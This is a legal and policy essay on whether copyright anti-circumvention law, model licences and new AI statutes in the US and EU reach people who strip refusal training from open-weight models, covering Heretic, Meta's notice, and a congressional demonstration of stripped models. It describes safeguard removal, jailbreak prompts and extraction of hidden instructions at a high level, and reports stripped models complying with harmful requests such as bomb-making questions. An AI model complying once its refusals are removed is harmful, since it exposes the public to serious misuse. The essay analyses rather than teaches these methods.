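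Better models also let their users do more harm. Stokel-Walker reported that when Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September, the model turned known browser flaws into working attacks in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were removed. A casual user with such a model may be able to do things that used to require a professional, which raises *r*.

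These two trends have opposite effects on the value of friction. Deterring casual users prevents more harm as they become more dangerous, but they also become harder to deter. Suppose that *r* for catastrophes rises from zero to one-thousandth while the share of casual users deterred falls to 50%. The measure would then prevent 27.5% of the risk instead of 5%, but the total risk would have doubled, and the risk remaining after the measure would be about one and a half times what it was before.

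## Whether existing anti-circumvention law covers safeguard removal

Section 1201 of the DMCA, the law used to take 321 Studios' software off the market, probably does not prohibit removing the safeguards from an open-weight model. It protects copyrighted works that sit behind a technical barrier, and the developer of an open-weight model has already released the whole file. Courts appear not to have ruled on the question, so the answer has to come from cases about printers, garage doors, games and websites, and from a 2024 US Copyright Office opinion about AI systems that run on a company's own servers. European law leads to much the same result for different reasons.

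### What a claimant would have to prove

To win against someone who removed a model's safeguards, a developer would have to show that copyright protects the model, that safety training "effectively controls access" to it, that altering the weights circumvents this control, and that the copyright owner did not permit the alteration. Some courts also require a link to copyright infringement. To win against someone who supplies a removal tool, the developer would still have to show that the model is protected and that safety training effectively controls access to it, and also that the trafficking ban covers the tool.

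Under the statute, a measure effectively controls access if, in its ordinary operation, a person must apply "information, or a process or a treatment" with the owner's authority to reach the work. DVD encryption qualifies because a player has to apply a licensed key. The statute defines circumvention as unscrambling or decrypting a work, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure.

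The penalties are heavy enough to matter to an individual. Chapter 12 of the copyright statute lets an injured person seek an injunction and damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention or each device supplied. If a court counted every copy, a programmer whose tool had 1,000 downloads could owe between $200,000 and $2.5 million. A first criminal offence carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $500,000. But according to the treatise chapter *Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, prosecutors must prove everything a civil claimant would, and also that the offender sought commercial advantage or private financial gain. Gary Bowser met that condition because he sold console hacks, but a hobbyist who gives away a removal program probably would not, even if section 1201 covered the program.

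Congress also wrote permanent exceptions into the section, including ones for law enforcement, encryption research, security testing and work to make programs compatible with one another. Several also cover tools people make for the permitted purpose.

### Whether anyone owns the weights

Copyright protects what people create. A developer chooses a model's training data and methods, but an automated process sets the weights, the billions of numbers in the finished file. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, therefore argue that copyright probably does not cover weights in most cases. They compare training a model with prompting an image generator. The Copyright Office treats a prompt as something like instructions to a commissioned artist, and will not register the resulting picture as the prompter's work. A developer has no more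 control over individual weights than a prompter has over the individual details of a picture.

US copyright law does not protect procedures or methods of operation, however they are written down. Model weights are arguably excluded as a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

A developer's best reply is that courts already protect compiled software, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people can't read it. People who download a model also copy the entire file, not just a functional part. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. They also doubt that a developer could claim the weights as a compilation of its training data, since developers mostly gather the data automatically and do not own the texts.

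Safety training could be the exception, because a developer could argue that it involves enough human creativity to support a copyright in the model's weights. Employees may write example answers and decide which principles the model should follow. However, they don't write the weights that training produces from those examples, which is an obstacle to the argument.

If the weights have no copyright, section 1201 does not protect them, no matter how strong the lock is. The US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit applied that rule in 2004 in *Lexmark v. Static Control*. Lexmark, a printer manufacturer, put a chip in its toner cartridges so its printers would reject other companies' refills, and sued Static Control for selling an imitation of the chip. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and Reverse Engineering*,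 some people saw this and other suits at the time over locks in durable goods as attempts to suppress competition. Lexmark claimed that its chip protected two copyrighted programs. The court found that one, a very short program for measuring toner, was probably not original enough for copyright, so the DMCA could not protect it.

### Whether safety training controls access

Lexmark's other program ran the printer, and the judges assumed that copyright protected it. The cartridge chip could stop the printer from working, but anyone who had bought a printer could read the program directly from its memory. The judges therefore held that the chip did not control access to the program, just as a lock on the back door of a house does not control access to the house when the front door has no lock.

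Safety training likewise does not restrict access to an open-weight model. Anyone who downloads the model can read, copy and change all of its weights without running it. The training affects only what the model produces when it runs. Henderson and Lemley also conclude that section 1201 is unlikely to apply to openly shared weights, because nobody has to get around an access control to reach them.

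Developers have no copyright in a model's dangerous answers, so they would struggle to argue that anti-circumvention law protects a safeguard as a lock on those answers rather than on the model file. American law requires a human author, and AI companies generally disclaim ownership of what their models produce. In *Lexmark*, the judges drew a similar distinction between a printer program, which produces no protected expression when it runs, and a game or a DVD, which does.

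The case most helpful to a developer is *MDY v. Blizzard*, which the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit decided in 2010. MDY sold a program that automatically played Blizzard's online game World of Warcraft. Blizzard used software called Warden to detect such programs and disconnect their users. The court held that Warden did not control access to the game's code, pictures and sounds, which players already had on their own computers, but did control access to the live experience of the game, which players could reach only by connecting to Blizzard's servers. So the law can protect a company's control over what happens when customers use its files, even if they already have all of them.

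The comparison with Blizzard's game fails because copyright protected the world that Blizzard's designers had created. A model's answer to a question about explosives has no human author, so copyright does not cover it. The user's own machine also generates the answer without connecting to the developer. A developer relying on section 1201 needs the same thing to be both copyrighted and locked. Safeguards lock the answers in a sense, but they do not lock the weights, which copyright might cover.

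A ruling from December 2025 also suggests that courts will not treat a request as a way of controlling access. Ziff Davis, which publishes Mashable and CNET, sued OpenAI for ignoring robots.txt, a file on its websites that tells automated programs which pages not to copy. Barry Sookman, who writes about copyright law, quotes Judge Sidney Stein's comparison of the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not control access to a lawn. Stein dismissed the section 1201 claim, and three days later he refused to let Ziff Davis amend it. The company had added that reputable operators program their software to obey the file, but in his view the file was still a request because it did not stop anyone who chose to ignore it.

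The *Ziff Davis* ruling, which compared robots.txt to a sign, does not settle the question, because safety training does restrict the user. An unaltered model refuses whatever the user would prefer, and the user has to do something to change that. *Lexmark* is the closer precedent. The authentication sequence in that case stopped people from running the printer's program but not from reading its code. Safety training similarly restricts a model's answers but doesn't stop anyone who has the weights from reading or copying them.

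Some courts have taken a broader view of what counts as a lock. Yout, a service that saves audio from YouTube, sued the American record industry's trade body for a ruling that Yout's software did not circumvent anything. The district court disagreed because the software modified part of a web address to reach files that were otherwise unavailable. Authors Alliance reports that Yout appealed, and that GitHub told the appeal court such a broad view could threaten ad blockers, screen readers and web archives. Even under that view, stripping safeguards from an open-weight model differs from using Yout, because the person doing it already has the file, while Yout's users got something YouTube had not already given them.

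### Refusals that protect other people's books

Developers also train models not to recite copyrighted text, such as parts of a Harry Potter novel that a model may have memorised. They could therefore also argue that such a refusal counts as a copy control. If so, section 1201 would cover tools for removing the safeguard, but not the removal itself.

Henderson and Lemley think that developers are unlikely to make this argument and even less likely to win with it. A user can get past a model's refusals by accident, for example by putting a question in the past tense. The argument would also hurt developers in the lawsuits brought by authors and publishers, who claim that models store copies of books. A developer could hardly deny that claim in one court while relying on it in another.

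A publisher could sue over a removal program, since anyone injured by a violation of section 1201 can bring a claim. It could argue that the program disables the refusals that protect its books. But it would have to show that the program was designed, used or marketed mainly for that purpose, and people who remove safeguards generally have other reasons.

### What the Copyright Office decided in 2024

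In the three-yearly review that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for an exemption to test AI systems for bias, inaccuracy and other harmful output without risking a claim under section 1201. The Librarian of Congress refused it on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who runs the Copyright Office, and the final rule took effect on 28 October (U.S. Copyright Office (2024)). The Register's main reason was that the researchers' work probably did not violate section 1201 in the first place. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) nevertheless reported the refusal as a defeat for the researchers.

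The U.S. Copyright Office recommendation divides AI guardrails into filters outside the model, hidden instructions that accompany the user's prompt, and alignment training, which includes safety training. The Register found that none of these effectively controls access to a work, because users do not need to apply any information, process or treatment to reach the system or its outputs. The system ordinarily accepts an almost unlimited range of prompts. Jailbreak prompts also did not seem to the Register to be circumvention, because the system processes them like any other prompt.

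Retraining a model is closer to safeguard removal. The Register wrote that a section 1201 claim based on retraining "would encounter several challenges". At a minimum, alignment training was unlikely to be an effective control, partly because research had shown that people can accidentally weaken it when retraining a model for a harmless purpose.

That last reason is weaker than it looks, because Judge Kaplan rejected a similar argument in the DeCSS case, where the defendants claimed that DVD encryption was too weak to be effective. If the law covered only locks that were hard to break, it would exclude the ones that most need legal protection. The accidents still matter, because Congress probably did not intend to make them circumvention. If safety training were an access control, a company might have circumvented it by adapting a model to answer questions about its own products and weakening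 the refusals without noticing.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a government agency the Register must consult, mostly agreed about the law's scope but supported an exemption anyway. According to the recommendation, NTIA (2024) disagreed about one technique. It thought that a researcher who tricked a model into revealing its hidden instructions, which the developer had trained it not to disclose, would be circumventing a technological measure. This reasoning does not easily apply to an open-weight model, because the developer has withheld nothing from the file the user downloads.

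The opinion is a limited precedent because the Register considered only systems that companies host on their own servers, not weights that people download, and because courts can disagree with the Copyright Office. Henderson and Lemley cite the office as agreeing that retraining a model to avoid its guardrails is not circumvention, but the Register's wording was less firm. Still, her reasoning applies more strongly to downloaded weights, because a hosted model at least sits behind a server that the user cannot open.

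The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, writing about a campaign by the Hacking Policy Council, welcomed the finding that jailbreak prompts, replacement accounts and ways around usage limits do not by themselves violate section 1201. But it regretted that researchers had received an interpretation rather than a legal safe harbour. On that point, the Register wrote that granting an unnecessary exemption might imply that everyone outside it was breaking the law.

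For its next review, the U.S. Copyright Office published its proposals on 28 October 2026 and grouped the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Supporters have until 7 December to comment, opponents until 22 February 2027, and supporters can reply until 22 March. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, names six of the classes, which cover captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games and repair, and none of the six concerns AI safeguards. He also reports that the office intends to keep the exemption for good-faith security research.

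*Unbalanced Interests* (Weinberg, 2026) describes dozens of organisations spending thousands of hours in 2023 and 2024 to get exemptions for activities that were otherwise lawful. Under the *Copyright Law of the United States*, an exemption for AI research would still not protect someone who supplied a removal tool.

### Altering the weights, with or without permission

If a court did accept safety training as an access control, the developer would have little trouble proving circumvention. The statute covers anyone who removes, deactivates or impairs a measure, and safeguard removal does all three. A jailbreak prompt fits those words much less well because it leaves the safeguard in place. Safeguard removal also goes further than what OpenAI allegedly did to Ziff Davis. Judge Stein held in that case that disregarding an instruction is not circumvention, but someone who removes a safeguard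 changes the model that produces the refusals.

An act counts as circumvention only if the copyright owner has not authorised it, and many developers authorise changes in advance. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, and OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under the Apache License 2.0. Both are standard open-source licences that let anyone modify the files and pass on the results for almost any purpose, with no exception for changes that remove refusals. A developer that has granted such a licence would find it very difficult to argue that removing the model's safeguards was unauthorised.

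Other developers, including Meta with its Llama models, permit modification but restrict how the models are used. Licensing law determines whether they can enforce those restrictions, but the restrictions at least let them argue that permission to modify did not cover removing safeguards.

*Chamberlain v. Skylink*, also decided in 2004, shows how a court may treat a seller that imposed no clear restriction. Chamberlain made garage-door openers that responded to constantly changing codes, and Skylink sold a universal remote that could open the same doors. The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that Chamberlain had to prove that its customers lacked authority to use the opener's software. It couldn't, because buyers were entitled to use that software and Chamberlain had not told them which remotes they could use.

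### The link to infringement

The *Chamberlain* judges also held that section 1201 applies only where the access is reasonably related to rights that copyright protects. A homeowner who opens a garage door does not infringe anyone's copyright, and Skylink's remote did not help people infringe. The judges feared that without this limit, a company could put a trivial program and a simple lock into any product and use the DMCA to keep out competitors.

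Under that rule, a claim over a stripped model would almost certainly fail, because the harm people fear from stripped models is fraud, abuse or violence, not unlicensed copying. Where the licence allows copying and modification, stripping the model does not infringe copyright either.

In *MDY*, the Ninth Circuit rejected the rule and read the ban on breaking access controls as a separate right, which a company can enforce even if nobody infringes its copyright. The statute's wording supports this reading, since the ban does not mention infringement. The disagreement matters because the Ninth Circuit covers California, where many AI companies are based, so a developer would want to sue there. Even under *MDY*, the developer would still need a copyrighted work, an effective control on access to it and a user who lacked permission.

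### Programs, guides and stripped models

A supplier is liable under the trafficking ban if the tool's maker designed it primarily for circumvention, if the tool has only limited commercially significant uses apart from circumvention, or if the supplier markets it for circumvention. *The Digital Millennium Copyright Act* (2001) quotes the first two of these tests.

Heretic would probably meet the primary-purpose test, because it is made to remove refusals. Its author also promoted it for that purpose, which would satisfy the marketing test. Ordinary software for retraining models would meet none of the three tests, since companies use it for many other things. But each test applies only to tools for circumventing a measure that effectively controls access to a protected work. If safety training is not such a measure, a program that removes it is not a circumvention tool, even if its author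 advertises it for that purpose.

The ban covers written guides less clearly than programs. It applies to any "technology, product, service, device, component, or part thereof", and a court would have to stretch the word "technology" to include an explanation in ordinary English. A defendant could also argue strongly that a research paper on how refusal works inside a model has a primary purpose other than circumvention. Banning either kind of document would raise free-speech objections.

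Most people who want a model without safeguards get one that someone else has already stripped, and the ban fits these stripped models worst of all. A stripped model doesn't circumvent anything, because its safeguards are already gone. It resembles a decrypted film rather than a decryption tool like DeCSS. Studios can act against people who share decrypted films because the sharing itself infringes copyright, but a developer that has licensed everyone to copy and modify its model has no such claim. So even if a court ruled for the developer on every disputed point, section 1201 would cover people who strip models and people who write the tools, but probably not people who only convert and republish stripped models.

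### European law

Article 6 of the 2001 directive protects technological measures designed to prevent or restrict acts that the copyright owner has not authorised. In *Nintendo v. PC Box* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered devices sold by PC Box that let Nintendo consoles run software from other sources, including unauthorised copies of games. The court accepted that the lock could be partly in the console and not only in the game. But it held that the law protects only measures aimed at acts that need the copyright owner's permission, such as copying, and that the protection must be proportionate. It said national courts should consider whether a less restrictive lock would have worked and what customers actually do with the devices.

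Developers train models to refuse to stop them from giving dangerous answers, not to prevent copying. Under the reasoning in *PC Box*, that purpose alone probably puts most safety training outside Article 6. *Chamberlain* leads to a similar result, but *PC Box* comes from the EU's highest court and binds every member state.

If a model counts as a computer program, a separate European directive on software applies, with a narrower rule. It requires countries to act against people who circulate a means of circumvention, or hold one for commercial purposes, but only if circumvention is its "sole intended purpose". It doesn't require them to ban circumvention itself. The Court of Justice applied the 2001 directive in *PC Box* because games, unlike a file of weights, also contain pictures and sound, which copyright protects in their own right. It is disputed whether weights are a program at all,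 and Henderson and Lemley cite European scholars who doubt that EU copyright protects them.

A more recent case concerned copyright in software rather than locks. Datel sold an add-on for Sony's portable PlayStation that let players use unlimited speed boosts in a racing game. It changed the values that the game stored in the console's memory while running, but not the game's code. In October 2024, the Court of Justice held in *Sony v. Datel* that the software directive protects a program's code but not these changing values, because nobody could reproduce the program from them.

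*Datel* is of limited use to most people who remove safeguards, because they change the weights in the saved file. Those weights are more permanent than a number in memory, and anyone who has them can reproduce the model. The ruling would be more useful to someone who suppresses refusals only while a model is running and leaves the file unchanged. It also confirms that a company cannot use software copyright to control everything its program does on a customer's machine.

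### A model that needs a key

Suppose instead that a developer distributes its model as an encrypted file that runs only when the developer's server sends a key to an approved machine. This closely resembles the encryption on a DVD. To reach the weights, the user must apply information (the key) with the developer's authority. The statute lists decrypting a work without permission as an example of circumvention, and a program written to do it would meet the trafficking tests. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that even researchers who break encryption in good faith probably remain liable if their purpose is something other than security.

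The weak point would still be whether copyright protects the weights. A developer could try to address this by encrypting them together with software its programmers wrote, so that anyone who decrypted the package also gained access to a work that copyright clearly protects. A court might not accept this if it shared the *Chamberlain* judges' worry about companies adding a trivial program to claim the DMCA's protection.

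A developer could also publish readable weights with a program that refuses to run altered copies. This would give the developer little protection under *Lexmark*, because anyone could load the same weights into different software.

If a developer encrypted a model's weights, anti-circumvention law could apply, but people could no longer inspect and adapt the model freely, so it would not be an open-weight model in the usual sense. The law would also protect the encryption, not the safety training. A program for stripping safeguards would be no more illegal than before, although people could not use it on this model until someone had decrypted the weights.

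The table compares a developer's position in the two cases and separates settled law from inference.

| Element | Openly published weights | Encrypted weights | How settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted work | Doubtful | Doubtful, but stronger if the package includes human-written code | Inference from general copyright rules |
| Effective access control | Very weak | Strong | The statute clearly covers encryption; its application to safety training is inference, supported by *Lexmark* and the Copyright Office |
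| Circumvention | Strong, if there is an access control | Strong | The statute names both removal and decryption |
| No permission | Very weak under open-source licences, arguable under restrictive ones | Strong | Settled that permission matters; the result depends on the licence |
| Link to infringement | Weak where courts require it | Stronger, if users then make unlicensed copies | American appeal courts disagree |
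| Trafficking tests | Easy to meet for purpose-built programs, but only if there is a protected lock | Easy to meet for decryption programs | The tests are settled; their application to AI tools is inference |
| EU law | Weak | Arguable | Settled that the lock must protect copyright; the status of weights is not |

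## Licences and laws aimed at AI models and tools

If anti-circumvention law does not cover safeguard removal, a developer can still write conditions into a model's licence, and a legislature can pass a law aimed at AI models or at the people who alter them. Many developers have written such conditions, but the only known action by a developer against people who remove safeguards is a legal notice that Meta sent in May 2026. No American law mentions safeguard removal, and the European rules on modifying models cover almost no one who does so.

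### What the licences allow

A licence permits something that the owner could otherwise forbid. DeepSeek and OpenAI have used two permissive licences, the MIT License and the Apache License 2.0. Both require people who pass the files on to keep the copyright and licence notices, and Apache also requires them to mark the files they changed. A producer who meets these conditions can remove a model's safeguards and distribute the result without breaching either licence.

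Meta's licence for Llama 4 is stricter. *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, a discussion on a forum about open-source software, quotes its grant of a "non-transferable and royalty-free limited license", which means that anyone who gets a copy from another user still needs permission from Meta. The licence text in ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of software licences, also prohibits spam, impersonation, fake reviews and using Llama with other tools designed to generate unlawful content. Meta's policy also forbids users to remove safety measures deliberately, so doing this to Llama 4 breaks the terms even if nobody does anything harmful with the result.

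The licence gives people who live in the European Union, and companies based there, no rights in Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. An EU producer so has no permission from Meta to alter those models for any purpose. AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* describes further limits on commercial use by companies with very many users and on training large competing models.

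### Whom a licence binds

A developer can enforce these conditions through copyright or through contract. Copyright binds everyone, while a contract binds only the people who agreed to it.

Suppose Ana accepts Meta's terms, downloads a Llama model, removes its safeguards and publishes the result. Ben converts her version to a smaller format and republishes it, and Carla downloads Ben's copy. If copyright protects the weights, all three need Meta's permission and none of them has it. If it doesn't, Meta has to rely on contract law, and only Ana clearly agreed to a contract. Ben and Carla may never have seen the terms, and most people who use models with their safeguards removed are in Carla's position.

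Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright covers model weights at all, and they think many open-weight licences with rules on responsible use are probably unenforceable. Meta might be unable to enforce its licence even against Ana. Federal copyright law can override a contract made under state law, and some American courts refuse to enforce terms that forbid copying that copyright law allows. Other courts are more willing to enforce such terms, so the outcome could depend on where Meta sued. Henderson and Lemley expect rules against harmful use to be somewhat easier to enforce than rules against competing with the developer, which also raise antitrust problems.

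As of 2025, no AI developer had gone to court to enforce terms restricting how people use its models. Some had suspended accounts, but that cannot stop a person running a downloaded model at home. The licence for Stable Diffusion, an image generator with open weights, prohibits using it to harass people. Many people have used it to make sexual images of others without their consent, which gave its developer obvious test cases, but it sued none of them. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue in August 2024, but the defendants were the owners of websites that misused open models, and the claim was based on California's business law rather than a model licence.

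Henderson and Lemley think the weak legal case deterred the developers from suing more than cost did, since some of them are among the largest companies in the world and can afford lawyers. A developer that sued and lost would also have shown everyone else that its terms could be ignored.

Governments have nevertheless treated these licences as a safeguard. In 2024 the NTIA, a government agency that also advised on the Copyright Office's AI exemption, asked about the risks of open models. Meta responded by pointing to the uses its Llama 2 policy prohibited. The agency then listed government review of licences before release as one policy option.

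California's AI Transparency Act requires AI developers to put hidden labels in generated content. A developer that licenses its system to others must require them by contract to keep the labelling working. If the developer learns that a licensee has disabled the labels, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system.

A legislature could write the same rule for refusals. One advantage over an ordinary licence is that the duty to stop would come from a statute as well as from a contract. But the developer would have to find out who had removed the model's refusals, and many people who do this use pseudonyms. Someone like Carla could also say that she was never a licensee.

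Henderson and Lemley argue that weak licences leave developers with fewer ways to prevent harm, but that strong ones would let companies create ownership rights that copyright does not give them, obstruct competitors and deter honest researchers. They would prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI are unlawful.

### Meta's notice to Heretic

In May 2026 the Heretic Free Software Project, led by Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, announced that Meta had served it with a legal notice. According to Techyon's summary of the announcement, *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, the notice came from a service provider acting for Meta. AI-RADAR's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* adds that it arrived by email.

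The project complied at once and removed every model derived from Llama from the repositories it controlled. It said that it was "recanting" the models, a reference to its own name. The rest of the announcement mocked Meta. It congratulated the company on having one of the 200 best model families, behind 168 models from 23 competitors on a public leaderboard, and mentioned the lawsuits and investigations that Meta faces over how it made Llama. It also sarcastically promised to help keep AI "controlled by those who have always known what is best for humanity".

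Meta's legal claims were never fully published. AI Productivity says they probably concerned the Llama licence, which is plausible because the project took down only Llama models. Meta could also have relied on copyright in the weights or on its rights in the Llama name, so it isn't clear whether it objected to the removal of safeguards or to some other breach. No court has considered the matter.

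The notice got one producer's Llama models taken down without a lawsuit, but the project kept publishing its program, which anyone could still use on their own Llama model. The project also could not delete copies of the removed models that other people had already made.

It also gave the project a reason to prepare for worse. In the same announcement, Weidmann's project said it had set up a mirror of its code on a hosting site in Germany and that more would follow. It also said it was working on ways to keep its models available without depending on any one company. An undated post by the Heretic Project opens by quoting what Giordano Bruno told the Inquisition judges who condemned him to death in 1600, that they might be more afraid to pass the sentence than he was to receive it. In the post, the project assesses how vulnerable it was. The German mirror was read-only, nearly all the models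 were on Hugging Face, an American company, and Weidmann was the only person who could change the code.

The early letters about DeCSS had a similar result: some people complied and others made more copies. Here, the same people did both.

Meta may have fewer grounds for such notices in future. Willison (2026) reports that Meta's newer open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, is under the Apache 2.0 licence, which would give Meta no licence terms to cite against someone who removed the model's safeguards.

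### Banning a tool for its purpose

A legislature can ban tools made for a particular harmful purpose instead of relying on licences. The British government took this approach to AI programs that generate sexual images of children. A clause in its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply anything made or adapted for creating such images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The clause covers information in electronic form, so it can apply to a file of model weights as well as a program. In December 2025 the government also announced a ban on "nudification" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude.

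Section 1201 also bans tools based on their purpose, but only if they defeat a lock on a copyrighted work. The British offence applies even if no one owns the model and no lock exists, and police and prosecutors can act without waiting for a company to sue. It also covers possession, so a redistributor who only stores and republishes such a model is as exposed to prosecution as its producer. A host that stores other people's files risks prosecution mainly once it knows what they are.

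But the offence covers very little safeguard removal. It applies to a producer who adapts an image model to depict child abuse, but probably not to one who removes all of a text model's refusals, even if the model will then write about abuse, because the offence concerns images and the producer did not adapt the model for that purpose. General-purpose image tools that will undress a person on request are a harder case, because a prosecutor would have to show that someone had made or adapted them for that use.

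Lawmakers could create a wider offence that bans any program made or promoted mainly to remove a model's refusals. Heretic would fit that description, as would the service sold by the Californian start-up Abliteration, whose website, Wright reports, advertises AI that "doesn't say no".

There is a serious case for such a law. Production of stripped models rose sharply after Heretic appeared, so a law that made the next such program hard to find could make a real difference to casual users. Companies that sell access would have to stop or leave the country, just as 321 Studios had to stop selling its DVD software. Ordinary software for retraining models would remain legal.

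The case against the wider offence is that a model that never refuses has lawful uses as well as unlawful ones, whereas almost nobody has a lawful use for a program designed to create images of child abuse. Banning such a program therefore has little effect on law-abiding people, but the wider offence would punish toolmakers for what some of their users do. Noam Schwartz, the chief executive of Alice, the company that tested Heretic, told NPR in the report carried by WYSU that the lawful uses of a model that never refuses include cybersecurity research and catching criminals. Toolmakers could also easily avoid the offence by presenting their programs as research tools for studying how models work, unless the law covered research tools as well. Heretic is already public, so a ban could slow its successors more than Heretic itself.

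### Duties on people who modify a model

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document each model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents.

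Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, someone who alters another company's model becomes a provider too if the alteration uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. The new provider's duties cover only the alteration. The guidelines are the Commission's reading of the Act and do not bind the courts.

Removing safeguards takes far less computation than that threshold. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ calculations, the threshold is a third of that, or 2 × 10²⁴. Removing the model's safeguards with Heretic might take ten minutes. A machine that performed 10¹⁵ calculations a second, which is fast for a home computer, would do 6 × 10¹⁷ in that time, less than a three-millionth of the threshold, and would need about 63 years to reach it.

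The Commission used computing power as a rough measure of how much an alteration changes a model. This is reasonable for most purposes, since thousands of companies adapt models to their own products and few make the models more dangerous. Removing refusals is an exception because it takes very little computing but greatly changes what the model will do.

The Commission or the EU's legislators could instead base the rule on the effect of the change. Anyone who knowingly published a version with much weaker refusals might have to test it for the worst dangers and publish the results, however much computing power they had used. Companies that weakened a model's refusals by accident would be exempt. This would be milder than a ban, and it would suit Abliteration, which has an address and paying customers, much better than it would suit hobbyists. Most producers publish only one stripped model,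 and few would pay for a safety assessment when they could publish under another name.

The EU's rules on modifiers require even less of redistributors. Converting a model to a smaller format takes little computing power, and the rules do not require hosts to check what their users upload.

### Duties on the original developer

The original developer is the easiest party to regulate because it is identifiable, has employees and money, and can change the model before release.

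The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter, which applies to models with systemic risk, is the most relevant to safeguard removal. Developers that sign it agree to use safeguards that withstand attacks, including attempts to retrain the model, and to take into account how they release the model. A signatory that publishes weights therefore has to consider what others will do to them. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the Act's duties apply to developers whether or not they sign.

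California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and report serious safety incidents to the state. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Neither law requires developers to make a model's refusals survive changes to the model, so a company could comply by stating honestly how it assesses the risk and doing what it promised.

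An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring developers to take reasonable care to prevent their largest models, and altered versions of them, from causing critical harm. Supporters thought it fair to hold a company responsible for alterations it could easily foresee. Opponents answered that nobody can control what strangers do with a published model, so a cautious company would not publish one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

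| | Producer | Redistributor | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| British offence on tools for creating child abuse images | Must not make or adapt one; general stripping probably not covered | Must not possess or supply one | At risk mainly once it knows |
| EU rules on people who modify models | Duties only above a third of the original computing power, which stripping never approaches | None for ordinary conversion | None |
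| EU code of practice, SB 53 and the RAISE Act | None | None | None |

The last row is empty because those measures apply only to the original developer. They can affect stripped models only indirectly, by making companies release models that are harder to strip or less dangerous once stripped. They also come too late for models already public. American state laws have another weakness: nearly half of new stripped models are made from Chinese originals, and a state would find it hard to collect a fine from a company with no office or assets in the United States.

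### Congress after the demonstration

In April 2026, when Congress was already discussing a national AI law, NCITE let members of the House question AI models that had been stripped of their safeguards. AI Law Wiki's *News House Jailbroken AI Demo Federal Framework 2026* (2026) describes a closed-door, bipartisan event at which the organisers hid the models' names and included some that still had their safeguards. Representative Gabe Evans said afterwards that the altered models answered when asked how to make a nuclear bomb. Another Republican, Andy Ogles, was frightened by how easily people could get such models "on kind of the black market". NPR pointed out that Hugging Face and GitHub, where people download the models and the tools for making them, are not black markets. Congress can regulate an American company that operates openly far more easily than an anonymous dealer.

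No federal statute forbids removing a model's safeguards or supplying the tools to do so, and the demonstration did not lead to one. Public accounts of the main federal bills of 2026 describe duties for developers and limits on state laws, but none mentions a ban on safeguard removal. No state appears to have passed such a ban either, although AI Law Wiki counted 19 states with new AI laws by April.

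The GUARDRAILS Act would cancel a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump sought to replace state AI laws with national rules, according to AI Law Wiki's *News GUARDRAILS Act Repeal AI Moratorium 2026* (2026). Despite its name, the bill is not aimed at the removal of AI safeguards.

Several other bills would indirectly affect models whose safeguards have been removed. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so in an emergency. Developers cannot do this to downloaded copies, so the bill would have to either exempt open-weight models or, in effect, prohibit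 their release.

Another proposal relies on lawsuits. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported in October on the CLAIM Act, a bill from Representative Lori Trahan that would lower the barriers to lawsuits against AI developers by outsiders whom their systems harm. That would give victims a financial reason to enforce the law, but they would still have to find out which model the criminal had used. The court would then have to decide whether to blame the company that trained the model, whoever removed its safeguards, or both.

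The most powerful proposals would let the government stop a release. In September, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were discussing requiring AI companies to show that they were taking reasonable precautions. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

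By early December, there were three more bills that would give the government a similar power. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act is the strictest because it would require developers to get approval before every release of an advanced model.

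Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so this power, however severe, is useful only before release. A sensible regulator would test the model with its safeguards removed, since some users will certainly remove them. However, the most capable open-weight models come from China, where an American refusal to allow release has no force.

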